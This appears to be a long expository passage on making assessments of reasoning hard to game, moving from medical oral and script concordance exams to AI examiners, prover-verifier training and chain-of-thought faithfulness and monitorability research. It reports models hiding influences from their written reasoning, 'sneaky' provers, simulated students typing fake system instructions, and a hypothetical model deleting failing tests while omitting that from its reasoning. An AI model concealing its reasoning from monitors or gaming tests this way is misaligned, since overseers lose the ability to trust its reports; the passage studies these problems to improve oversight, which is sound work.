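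They also questioned the reliability figures. Cronbach's alpha doesn't show whether candidates would get similar scores on another day or against another panel. In the example, if two of the five experts who chose +1 had chosen 0 instead, an answer of 0 would earn full marks and +1 would earn 0.6. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 experts for important examinations, which makes such reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

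Fournier and colleagues warned in 2008 that students would notice if most of the best answers were −1 or +1, and advised question writers to spread the best answers over the whole scale. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018), in *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items*, tested this advice on ten examination papers from 2012 to 2016. In 2012, before the questions were balanced, third-year students averaged 50.2%. They would have averaged 55.6% if they had answered −1 instead of −2 and +1 instead of +2. From 2013, with balanced questions, students averaged 57.4%. Avoiding the extremes in the same way would have lowered that to 46.7%, and always choosing the midpoint would have scored 23.9%.

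A score of 23.9% is about what a candidate should get by giving the same answer to every question if the best answers are evenly spread, since that answer would get full marks on a fifth of the questions and a little partial credit on the rest. Balancing therefore removes most of the advantage of both tricks. An examiner can run the same calculation on any script concordance test before using it, because the calculation needs only the panel's answers.

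Balancing the test with more questions on which most experts choose −2 or +2 makes the midpoint a worse guess. But according to Fournier and colleagues, these questions often have clear answers, so adding them may make the test more like an ordinary multiple-choice examination, when it was meant to assess judgement under uncertainty. Question writers can limit this by choosing findings that strongly change the odds of a diagnosis without settling it.

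Balanced questions don't help if the panel is wrong. If most of the ten experts overestimate the risk from long flights, a candidate who knows the true risk loses marks for it. Candidates also only mark a point on a scale, so an examiner can learn why they chose it only by asking, as some researchers have done. Examiners could test the panel by including some cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis and checking whether the experts' most common answers were in the right direction.

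## Making an assessment of reasoning hard to game

Whether examiners use a checklist, an overall rating or a panel's answers, candidates can hand in reasoning that isn't their own, prepare for a case they know is coming, or show only their best work. Some safeguards help whatever the scoring method. They take time or money, or make results harder to compare, and each leaves some kinds of gaming possible.

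### Unscripted follow-up questions

Suppose Karl memorises a model answer about breathless patients and writes it out in an exam. It earns him 10 points more than his own attempt would have. If an examiner then asks why the scan matters and he can't say, he ends up 30 points below what his own attempt would have earned. If the examiner probes a share p of answers, and every probe exposes a memorised one, Karl's average gain per answer is:

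average gain = (1 − p) × 10 − p × 30

A candidate who rehearses gains 6 points on average if the examiner probes one answer in ten, nothing if the examiner probes one in four, and loses 10 if the examiner probes half. Rehearsing stops raising the average score once p, the share of answers probed, reaches gain ÷ (gain + loss), where gain is the points added when a rehearsed answer isn't probed and loss is the points lost when it is. The examiner can therefore leave most answers unprobed, provided candidates can't predict which ones will be probed.

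Real probes are less reliable. If a follow-up exposes a memorised answer only half the time, the examiner has to probe half the answers. If it works one time in five, Karl still gains 2 points on average even when the examiner probes every answer. With a harsher penalty of 90 points, and probes that always work, the examiner needs to probe only one answer in ten. But honest candidates sometimes freeze. If they do so on a tenth of probes and are penalised as Karl is, they lose an average of 0.75 points per answer under the first scheme and 0.9 under the harsher one.

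In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe a business course at New York University whose students submitted thoughtful project analyses. When questioned in class, many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer breaks down within one or two follow-up questions, but they did not measure how often this happens.

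A follow-up question can also give away the answer. *Developing a viva exam to assess clinical reasoning in pre-registration osteopathy students* (Orrock, Grace and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of an oral exam with 30 students. Observers noticed that examiners who prompted a student or clarified a question tended to lead the student to certain answers. The prompting also made examiners overrun the 15 minutes they had for each case.

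*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed exam designed to be hard to game. One AI model interviews the student without seeing the rubric. A second, hidden model has the rubric and tells the interviewer what to ask about next. Students get full credit for a point only if they raise it without specific prompting.

Challen and Zilles first tested the exam on 11 simulated students, six of whom tried to cheat, for example by coaxing out answers or typing fake system instructions. The topic was an invented method in ecology, because a model playing an ignorant student may know too much about a real method. All six students who tried to cheat got the lowest grade.

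The exam was still lenient. After a small university course used it, a different AI model reread 40 graded transcripts and gave the top grade to 2 of them, whereas the exam had given it to 20. Challen and Zilles then added a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. It got the top grade because the hidden model had included terms from the reference answer in its instructions to the interviewer. A fresh reading of the finished transcript lowered that grade by two levels. Challen and Zilles now plan to take the final grade from such a reading. Human examiners could do the same by having a colleague mark a recording. It is less clear how strict the second reader should be, since Challen and Zilles agreed on only six of ten transcripts.

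### Oral examinations as a response to AI-written coursework

Universities have returned to oral questioning largely because students can hand in work that AI wrote. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, reports in *Making AI work for students* (2026) that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the skills being assessed, and that detection tools don't reliably catch them. The regulator expects secure assessments, which prevent students from using AI, to be the most effective in many cases.

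*'You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam'* (Gecker, 2026) describes an engineering class at Cornell in which 70 students defend their written problem sets in 20-minute sessions. Each round takes more than 23 hours, and there are several rounds a semester. The staff offset some of that time by grading only the defense. Another Cornell professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview, which takes 12 hours in total but leaves little time for a second question.

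*Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the Berkeley mathematician Richard Borcherds now gives credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. This removes a reason to cheat, but the marks no longer show what anyone has learned.

AI examiners make oral exams much cheaper. At NYU, 36 students in late 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 took an oral exam with an AI voice, answering questions about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models graded each transcript, then revised their marks in light of one another's reasons. Ipeirotis and Rizakos put the full cost of a 30-minute exam at about $3.40, compared with roughly $21 per student for two human graders. More than 2,500 students at over 20 universities have used the system, according to its website, NYU Stern's *Viva*.

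The grades are less well tested than the technology. In the first group, the three models gave identical marks 29% of the time before they read one another's reasons and 74% after. Some of that agreement may come from deference, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that no experts have regraded the exams blind. Students also took the exam at home, where a second AI system could have fed them answers through a headset, and a fluent student could have repeated them without detection. Challen and Zilles avoided this problem in their end-of-semester exam by using locked-down computers in a supervised room.

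Oral exams may also reward fluency. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that they will penalise students who stammer, and Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities risk rewarding smooth talkers without teaching anyone to speak well. The NYU survey supports part of this concern. One international student knew the material but struggled to put it into English under pressure. In the first group, 83% of respondents found the exam more stressful than a written one. The share fell to 63% in the second group, after improvements that included a calmer voice and fewer three-part questions. Letting students type their answers, as Challen and Zilles did, would help those who struggle with speech.

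### Coaching for oral examinations

Candidates can prepare for the questioning with practice exams or a coach. Ipeirotis and Rizakos see no harm in this, because a student who has rehearsed enough to handle any follow-up has learned the material. Their argument is reasonable for content, but a coach can also teach a candidate to sound organised and confident. The anaesthesiology board grades presentation, so such coaching could raise candidates' scores without improving their decisions.

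The NYU results show how hard it is to tell learning from exam preparation. The first group averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments. The lecturers then gave the topic more class time, and the next group averaged 2.70. The second group may have understood experiments better, or may have learned what the examiner wanted to hear. The two groups also had different students and took somewhat different versions of the exam.

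A medical board could measure the effect of coaching by offering it to a random half of volunteers, then giving everyone an oral exam and a set of unfamiliar written cases. If coaching raised only the oral scores, it would have taught candidates to perform well in the oral exam without improving their reasoning.

### Unseen variants and the choice of cases

A memorised answer fits one case, so an examiner can guard against memorisation by changing the case. If a breathless woman's scan shows a clot and her heart looks normal, a memorised answer about heart failure becomes wrong. The examiner then has to write variants and keep them equally hard. Orrock and colleagues used 20 cases so that students at the same university would not share one, and found no significant difference in scores between cases. But only about three students took each case, far too few to establish that the cases were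 equally difficult.

An examiner who wants to rule out memorisation completely can invent the subject, as Challen and Zilles did. A law examiner could write a fictional statute. An invented subject also removes the benefit of real knowledge, so it suits a test of reading and argument better than a test of medical judgement. Variants of a question don't prevent memorisation if they differ only in names and numbers, because candidates can memorise a template.

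Examiners should also choose which cases a candidate defends. Suppose a surgeon handled 3 of 35 operations badly. If the surgeon picks 12 to present, the board will see none of the three. If the board picks 12 at random, it has a 73% chance of seeing at least one, or 38% if it picks only five. This fails if the surgeon leaves the bad cases off the list the board picks from, so boards need audits.

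An examiner that chooses freely may still choose predictably. The first NYU examiner had instructions to pick a case at random from a list of eight, but it chose the same one in 6 of its first 7 exams. Students who compared notes could have prepared for it. When a simple program drew the case instead, no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

Human examiners can misuse the same freedom. In Germany's final medical oral, examiners choose their own tasks, and nobody sets the grading criteria in advance. *The impact of a dedicated training program for oral examiners* (Oechsner, Geiler and Huber-Lang, 2013) surveyed clinicians who had attended examiner training. Of the 59 who answered, 34 had seen at least one candidate pass whom they considered incompetent. Only about a sixth of those invited took part, and the survey doesn't show how many such candidates there were. Still, the finding is a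 good reason to combine a random draw with fixed standards.

### Many short cases

Using many short cases limits what a candidate can gain from one leaked question or one well-rehearsed topic. One prepared case accounts for half the marks in a two-case exam but only 2.5% in a 40-case exam. Having many cases also reduces the problem of case specificity, as in Canada's key-feature exam.

Covering more cases means examining each in less depth. Seventy minutes of questioning allows 35 minutes on each of two cases, but less than two minutes on each of 40, so candidates can do well by recognising typical presentations. One solution is to have everyone answer 40 cases in writing, then question each candidate for three minutes on each of ten cases drawn at random. This takes half an hour per candidate and covers one case in four, the rate at which Karl's memorised answers no longer give him an advantage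 if the questions are good.

### Withholding the result and some of the criteria

A candidate who knows how a case ended can work backwards to reasons that fit. The candidate therefore has to record the reasons before the result is known. The examiner should also mark the reasons without knowing the result. This prevents the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, so lucky candidates don't get credit for good judgement.

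Hiding the result from graders means preparing records that don't reveal it, and a stray note about a transfer to intensive care can give it away. Graders who don't know the right diagnosis also find it harder to fault a plausible argument for a wrong one. They could mark once without the result and again with it, and change a mark only if they can point to something the candidate should have noticed at the time.

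Withholding some of the criteria makes it harder to write to a checklist. The Good Judgment Project hid some of its criteria from forecasters, and Rubric Dropout does something similar in AI training.

Students can't learn from hidden grading criteria and may reasonably object to them. A fair compromise is to publish the qualities that matter, such as considering evidence against one's own diagnosis, and keep the scoring items for each case private. Those items won't stay secret if candidates compare notes after the exam. An AI model can learn to meet criteria it never sees, because training repeatedly reinforces whatever scores well.

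### Explanations that another person can use

Padding and jargon may impress a grader but seldom help someone who has to act on the explanation. An examiner can therefore test Ines's write-up by giving it to students who face a similar patient and seeing whether they diagnose that patient correctly. The Good Judgment Project used a simpler version of this test when it had forecasters rate how useful other people's comments were.

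Testing explanations this way takes many readers. To show that a write-up raises readers' success from 70% to 80%, an examiner would need 229 readers who had seen it and 229 who had not. That isn't feasible for one student's coursework, but it is for a textbook or an AI model that will explain things to thousands of people. Persuasive explanations can be wrong, so the test should include some faulty ones to see whether readers reject them.

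### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned this idea into a training method at OpenAI. Using school arithmetic problems with known answers, they first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that convinced the verifier. The prover had to write correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They repeated the process for several rounds, each time training a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

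The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- −1 if v is zero or less
- v if v is positive and the solution suits the role
- −v if v is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role

Suppose the verifier scores the flawed pharmacy solution, which ends in 56 tablets instead of 54, at 0.8 above average. The prover loses 0.8 if it wrote the solution in the helpful role and gains 0.8 if it wrote it in the sneaky role.

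Kirchner and colleagues then gave people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get answers right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. Under the new method, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as solutions from before training, and more of them were correct.

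*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only on answers. The method failed when the verifier was too weak or too strong. It worked with verifiers that had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Training also made the prover better at writing sneaky solutions that people fail to catch, although that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

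Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker model can check them, while keeping the same answers. In their tests with small models, accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewritten explanation may also have little to do with how the first model found the answer, because a different model wrote it.

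Both methods need problems with known answers for training, and a checker that works in training may still fail in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines a more realistic situation, in which a person reviews a trained model's answer and may make mistakes.

### Which safeguard stops which kind of gaming

| Safeguard | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
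| Unscripted follow-up questions | Handing in an answer one doesn't understand | Live coaching; picking up the answer from the examiner's hints |
| Unseen variants | Memorising the answer to a known case | Memorising a template that fits every variant |
| Cases drawn by the examiner | Presenting only one's best work | Leaving bad cases off the list |
| Many short cases | Preparing a few topics and hoping they come up | Recognising typical cases without much reasoning |
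| Graders who don't know the result | Passing off luck as judgement | Leaving clues to the result in the record |
| Criteria partly undisclosed | Writing to the checklist | Working out the criteria from repeated marks |
| Explanations tested on other people | Padding and jargon | Persuasive errors, unless the test counts readers' mistakes |
| Training against a weaker checker | Unreadable solutions and errors the checker can catch | Errors too subtle for the checker |

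## Testing whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

A candidate who answers every follow-up question well may still have reached her decision differently from how she says she did, as Ines may have done after seeing four heart failure patients in a row. To check, an assessor has to change something that could have influenced the decision and see whether the decision changes too. Psychologists have long tested people this way, and AI researchers now use the same method on models.

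### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

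An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is closer to professional problem-solving. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

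People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moved the students were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect.

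That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people often don't remember what influenced them and instead pick a cause that seems plausible. An outsider with the same general beliefs would pick the same cause. If this explanation is right, stated reasons will be accurate when the real influence is obvious and plausible, and wrong when it isn't, as with the position of a pair of stockings.

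Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people's explanations to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. A doctor reading a scan also has more to reason about than a shopper comparing identical stockings. So the experiments show that a fluent explanation can be wrong, but they don't show how often doctors' explanations are wrong.

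In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues devised an experiment that caught people giving reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, sometimes pointing to a feature that only that face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued their work.

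### Judges' written reasons

Judges have far more practice than shoppers at giving reasons, and more time. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal and write down their reasons. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes in the Bosnian war by sending ammunition, fuel and other support to the armed group that committed them. The only question was whether the law requires such help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution concedes in the briefs, reproduced in the study's *Online Appendix*, that the general must go free if the law requires this.

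Each judge was randomly assigned to read about one of two defendants. One was a Serb who later became chairman of a party called United Serbia. The other was a Croat who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and whose lawyers added a paragraph expressing his regret for the bloodshed. These details have no bearing on the legal question. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions, one helpful to the prosecution and the other to the defendant.

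The judges upheld the Serb's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the Croat's, while the earlier decision had no detectable effect. But in their written reasons, they discussed the earlier decision and other legal and policy arguments, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Law professors the researchers surveyed had expected the earlier decision to matter more.

The experiment doesn't show which judges were influenced, or whether they knew it. Many may have voted the same way they would have for the other man. The two versions also differed in several ways, including the man's nationality, his later career and his regret, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

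Later studies had mixed results. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. They again found an effect of sympathy for the defendant, and estimated that it was larger than the barely detectable effect of precedent. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence of a sympathy effect when 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. By the formula used earlier for comparing two doctors, a study of yes-or-no decisions with about 30 judges per version can reliably detect only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

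The results depend on who is tested as well as on the case. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite law schools. The students' decisions followed the law rather than their sympathies. A law school that found its students' stated reasons were their real ones therefore could not assume the same would be true if those students became judges.

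### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blame many inaccurate explanations on the questions that researchers ask. If shoppers never paid attention to the position of the stockings, they had no memory of its influence to report, and a question about it forced them to guess. Ericsson and Simon argue that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to, as long as they report it at the time.

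They distinguish three levels of report. At the first, people say words that are already in their minds, such as the numbers in a sum. At the second, they first have to put something into words, such as an image of a swinging cord. At the third, they have to select or work out something extra, such as their motives. Third-level reports are the least trustworthy, and asking for them can change how people do the task by drawing their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Explanations given afterwards also suffer because memories fade. Someone who has to explain a general method after a long series of cases will piece it together from whichever cases come to mind.

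An examiner can apply this by having Ines talk through the case as each result arrives, without asking her to justify anything. Specific remarks are better evidence than general ones. If she says unprompted that the swollen calf worries her and then opens the scan before the X-ray, that is hard to explain unless she was thinking of a clot. Her saying yes when asked whether she considered a clot is weaker evidence, because she might say yes even if she hadn't.

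Thinking aloud can't reveal an influence that the speaker never notices, so it would probably not have exposed the effect of the stockings' position. It may also make experts look worse than they are. Ericsson and Simon note that thinking becomes automatic with repetition and leaves fewer intermediate steps to report. An examiner who gave a mark for each spoken step would penalise experienced doctors, just as long checklists can. A candidate who knows an examiner is listening also has a reason to say what sounds rigorous.

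### Sound explanations behind credited answers

Medical educators have used a written form of thinking aloud to test whether students earn marks for the right reasons. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, gave 209 students practice script concordance questions, which are scored by comparing students' answers with those of an expert panel. The students wrote down their reasoning before choosing an answer on a rating scale. Of the 2,379 answers that earned full or partial credit, 2,369 (99.6%) came with reasoning that matched the experts'.

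This is good evidence that students rarely earned credit by misunderstanding the case and getting lucky. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because nobody gains much by gaming a practice test. Only the first author compared the students' explanations with the experts', and the cases were simple. Some explanations also fit more than one answer. "A swollen leg makes a clot more likely" is a correct reason for choosing either +1 or +2, so it can't show why a student chose one over the other.

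Wan and colleagues tested whether the reasoning was sound, not whether it was the real reasoning. Writing the reasons before the answer makes it harder to invent them afterwards, but a student can still start with a hunch and write an argument for it.

### The hint test

A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, since the model writes it before giving its answer. Researchers test whether it is faithful much as Maier tested his problem-solvers, by slipping in a hint. They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again, adding a hint that points to an option the model did not choose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model now answers B, the hint is the likely cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

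disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the hint changes 40 of its answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those. The disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because nothing indicates that the hint affected them.

Some switches may be accidental, since models often answer the same question differently when asked again. If this model would change 6 answers in 100 without a hint, and a third of those changes were to the hinted option, about 2 of the 40 switches would have nothing to do with the hint. Researchers can estimate that number by asking the questions twice without hints.

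The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for lack of space.

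Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training than on its size, and also varied with the kind of hint. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

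In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgements. A simpler explanation is that answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

The rates also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three such methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Two studies may therefore report rates that differ by that much even if their models behave the same way.

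What a missing acknowledgement proves is also debatable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention doesn't prove the hint had any influence. For example, a hint might prompt a model to re-examine option B and find a good argument for it. That argument would be a real reason for the answer, though not a complete account of how the model reached it. Wrong hints make a stricter test, because no sound argument leads to the hinted answer.

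### Influences that models leave out

People who use AI models rarely supply a hint as conspicuous as an expert's opinion about the answer, but they do mention irrelevant details. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), Duzan and Cooper Stickland added such details to four kinds of task and gave the tasks to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Another model then read each chain of thought and judged whether the detail had played a role. The table shows how often that model detected the influence when the detail had changed the result.

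| Task | Example of a detail | Influence detected |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | Someone has criticised one airline's labour practices | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | The poet is vegan | 57% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | The right answers to the sample questions are all in the same position | 5% in six models, 75% in the seventh |
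| Choosing a software library for a program | A colleague prefers another library | 93% |

The detail had a substantial influence in the first task, reversing between 31% and 53% of choices, depending on the model. The researchers also told the reader exactly which detail to look for, an advantage an ordinary reader would lack. Its judgements matched people's in 88% of a sample of cases. However, it saw only a summary of the three Claude models' reasoning, and a more capable reader might detect more.

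Models disclosed more when they needed the chain of thought to act on the detail. In one version of the first task, Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced the remark about an airline with facts scattered through the request. The model had to connect them to learn, for example, that a contractor working for the airline's operator had withheld overtime pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on comparable cases. Most models needed to write out their reasoning once there were six facts to connect, but Claude Sonnet and Opus didn't need to until there were about 15. More capable models may therefore be able to leave more out of their written reasoning.

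When the researchers told models to ignore irrelevant details and focus on practical factors such as price and convenience, detection in the first task fell from 16% to 5%, but the details changed almost as many choices as before. Baron and Hershey's students also called outcomes irrelevant but still let them affect their ratings. Similarly, graders told to disregard a candidate's accent may stop mentioning it in their comments but still let it affect their marks.

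### Steps that look important

Even a chain of thought that leaves nothing out can mislead a reader about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step contributed. As in automatic step labelling, they had a model finish its solution repeatedly from each point (50 times here), but they counted how often it reached its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

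importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in steps that read almost alike. It first checked whether it had set up the problem wrongly. This did not change the chance of reaching its final answer, so the step had an importance of zero. Later it checked whether it had put a point in the wrong place. It had, and correcting the point raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, giving that step an importance of 0.42.

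Steps that changed the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, at about 2% in the smallest model tested. Other models were poor at picking them out from the text, even after special training. Of the steps the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were important in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8–16% were in solutions with right answers. One likely reason is that wrong solutions often go wrong where the model states its answer, an easy place to guess.

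A necessary step can have no importance on this measure. In the pharmacy problem, a good model will multiply 60 by 12 whether or not the solution already includes that step, so including it changes nothing. The measure is most informative when the model could easily have reached a different answer. The models that wrote the solutions were also all small by current standards.

Du and colleagues also used their measure on the hint test, with 100 everyday moral disputes. The share of one model's chains of thought that contained at least one important step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with one, because the hint made the model very likely to give the hinted answer before it wrote anything. Much of the reasoning that followed had no effect on the answer, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

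*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) defines a step's importance differently, by whether the model can still reach the right answer without it. A small share of the steps was enough to reach the right answer. The researchers could not accurately identify these steps from the text, but they could from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. An assessor of models may therefore be able to check stated reasoning against internal evidence, which an examiner of students cannot do.

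### What an assessor can do

An assessor should treat stated reasons as evidence of how someone decided, and compare them with other evidence. The most direct way to get that evidence is to change one fact at a time, as judges do informally in moot court.

| | Changing the fact changes the decision | Changing the fact makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons mention the fact | The reason is probably real | The reason may be decoration, or other reasons may be enough |
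| The reasons don't mention the fact | The explanation leaves something out | The fact probably didn't matter |

Suppose Ines says she diagnosed heart failure because of the X-ray and the blood marker. If the examiner makes the blood marker normal and she keeps her diagnosis, her explanation may still be faithful, because the X-ray alone may have convinced her. The examiner should then make both findings normal. If she still diagnoses heart failure, she must be relying on something she didn't mention.

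People remember the first version of a case, so the examiner should put other cases between the two versions or give them to different candidates. Using different candidates can reveal a bias in a group but not in an individual. A developer can give a model each version in a separate conversation, as many times as necessary.

A small test can detect a strong influence. If judges upheld 85% of one defendant's convictions and 40% of another's, about 12 judges per version of the case would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a weaker influence takes far more judges, so a small test that finds no hidden influence can rule out only a strong one.

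The assessor can also compare stated reasons with a pattern of past decisions. Suppose Ines recorded her first impression of 120 breathless patients before any test results arrived. She suspected heart failure in 42 of the 60 she saw just after a run of heart failure cases, and in 27 of the other 60. The assessor should first check that the runs didn't come from a season when heart failure is more common, which would give her a good reason to suspect it. If the patients were otherwise alike, chance would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time, so recent cases are probably influencing her, even if she never mentions them.

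None of this would show that Ines was lying, since she may be as unaware of the influence as the shoppers were. Asking her for a fuller explanation is unlikely to help. It would be better to change how she works, for example by having her list three possible diagnoses before settling on one, and then check whether the gap narrows.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A developer may not need a complete account of how a model thinks to find out whether it is cheating on its tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore measure monitorability rather than faithfulness. They define it as how accurately a monitor (a person or another model) can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

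Reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful explanation in French, read by a monitor that doesn't understand French. Reasoning can also be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a model writes that it will alter a test to save time, when its training has actually taught it to get a passing score by any means. The stated motive is false, but a reader can still see that the model is about to cheat. Monitorability therefore depends on the reader as well as the writer, and a chain of thought can be monitorable for one purpose but not another.

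Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. One changes the model's input, as the hint test does, and asks whether the monitor can tell that this changed the behaviour. Another uses problems with only a few possible solution methods and asks whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The third uses behaviour that the researchers can verify independently. For example, if a model passes all the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to find signs of that. The basic score, which they adapt for tests that change the input, is:

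monitorability = share of real cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and leaves 90% of honest work unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues conclude that most leading models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. But an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put Guan and colleagues' overall scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, while on a comparable measure they found scores of 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 for their own four tasks. A developer who needs to detect a particular kind of influence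 should test for that kind specifically.

Follow-up questions help with models too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking models afterwards whether they had meaningfully used the hint. This improved monitorability, but mostly when the monitor could read the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying. The reply alone, which is all an examiner gets from a student, helped less.

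## Deciding whether to reward a model's written reasoning

A developer who can catch cheating by reading a model's chain of thought may also want to train on it, raising the reward for good reasoning and lowering it for bad. This may improve the reasoning, but the model may also learn to write whatever the grader rewards, which would make its chain of thought worse evidence of how it reached its answer.

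The risk depends largely on what the grader can check. A grader who rewards correct steps in mathematics can check "720 − 180 = 560" by doing the subtraction. A grader who rewards the model for disclosing what influenced its answer can remove the hint, ask the question again, and see whether the answer changes.

Good intentions are harder to reward than good results. Suppose a model is repairing a program and writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault. To avoid a penalty for the deletion, the model has to stop deleting tests. But if the grader penalises the sentence, the model can also avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out, and still delete the test.

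### The case for leaving the chain of thought ungraded

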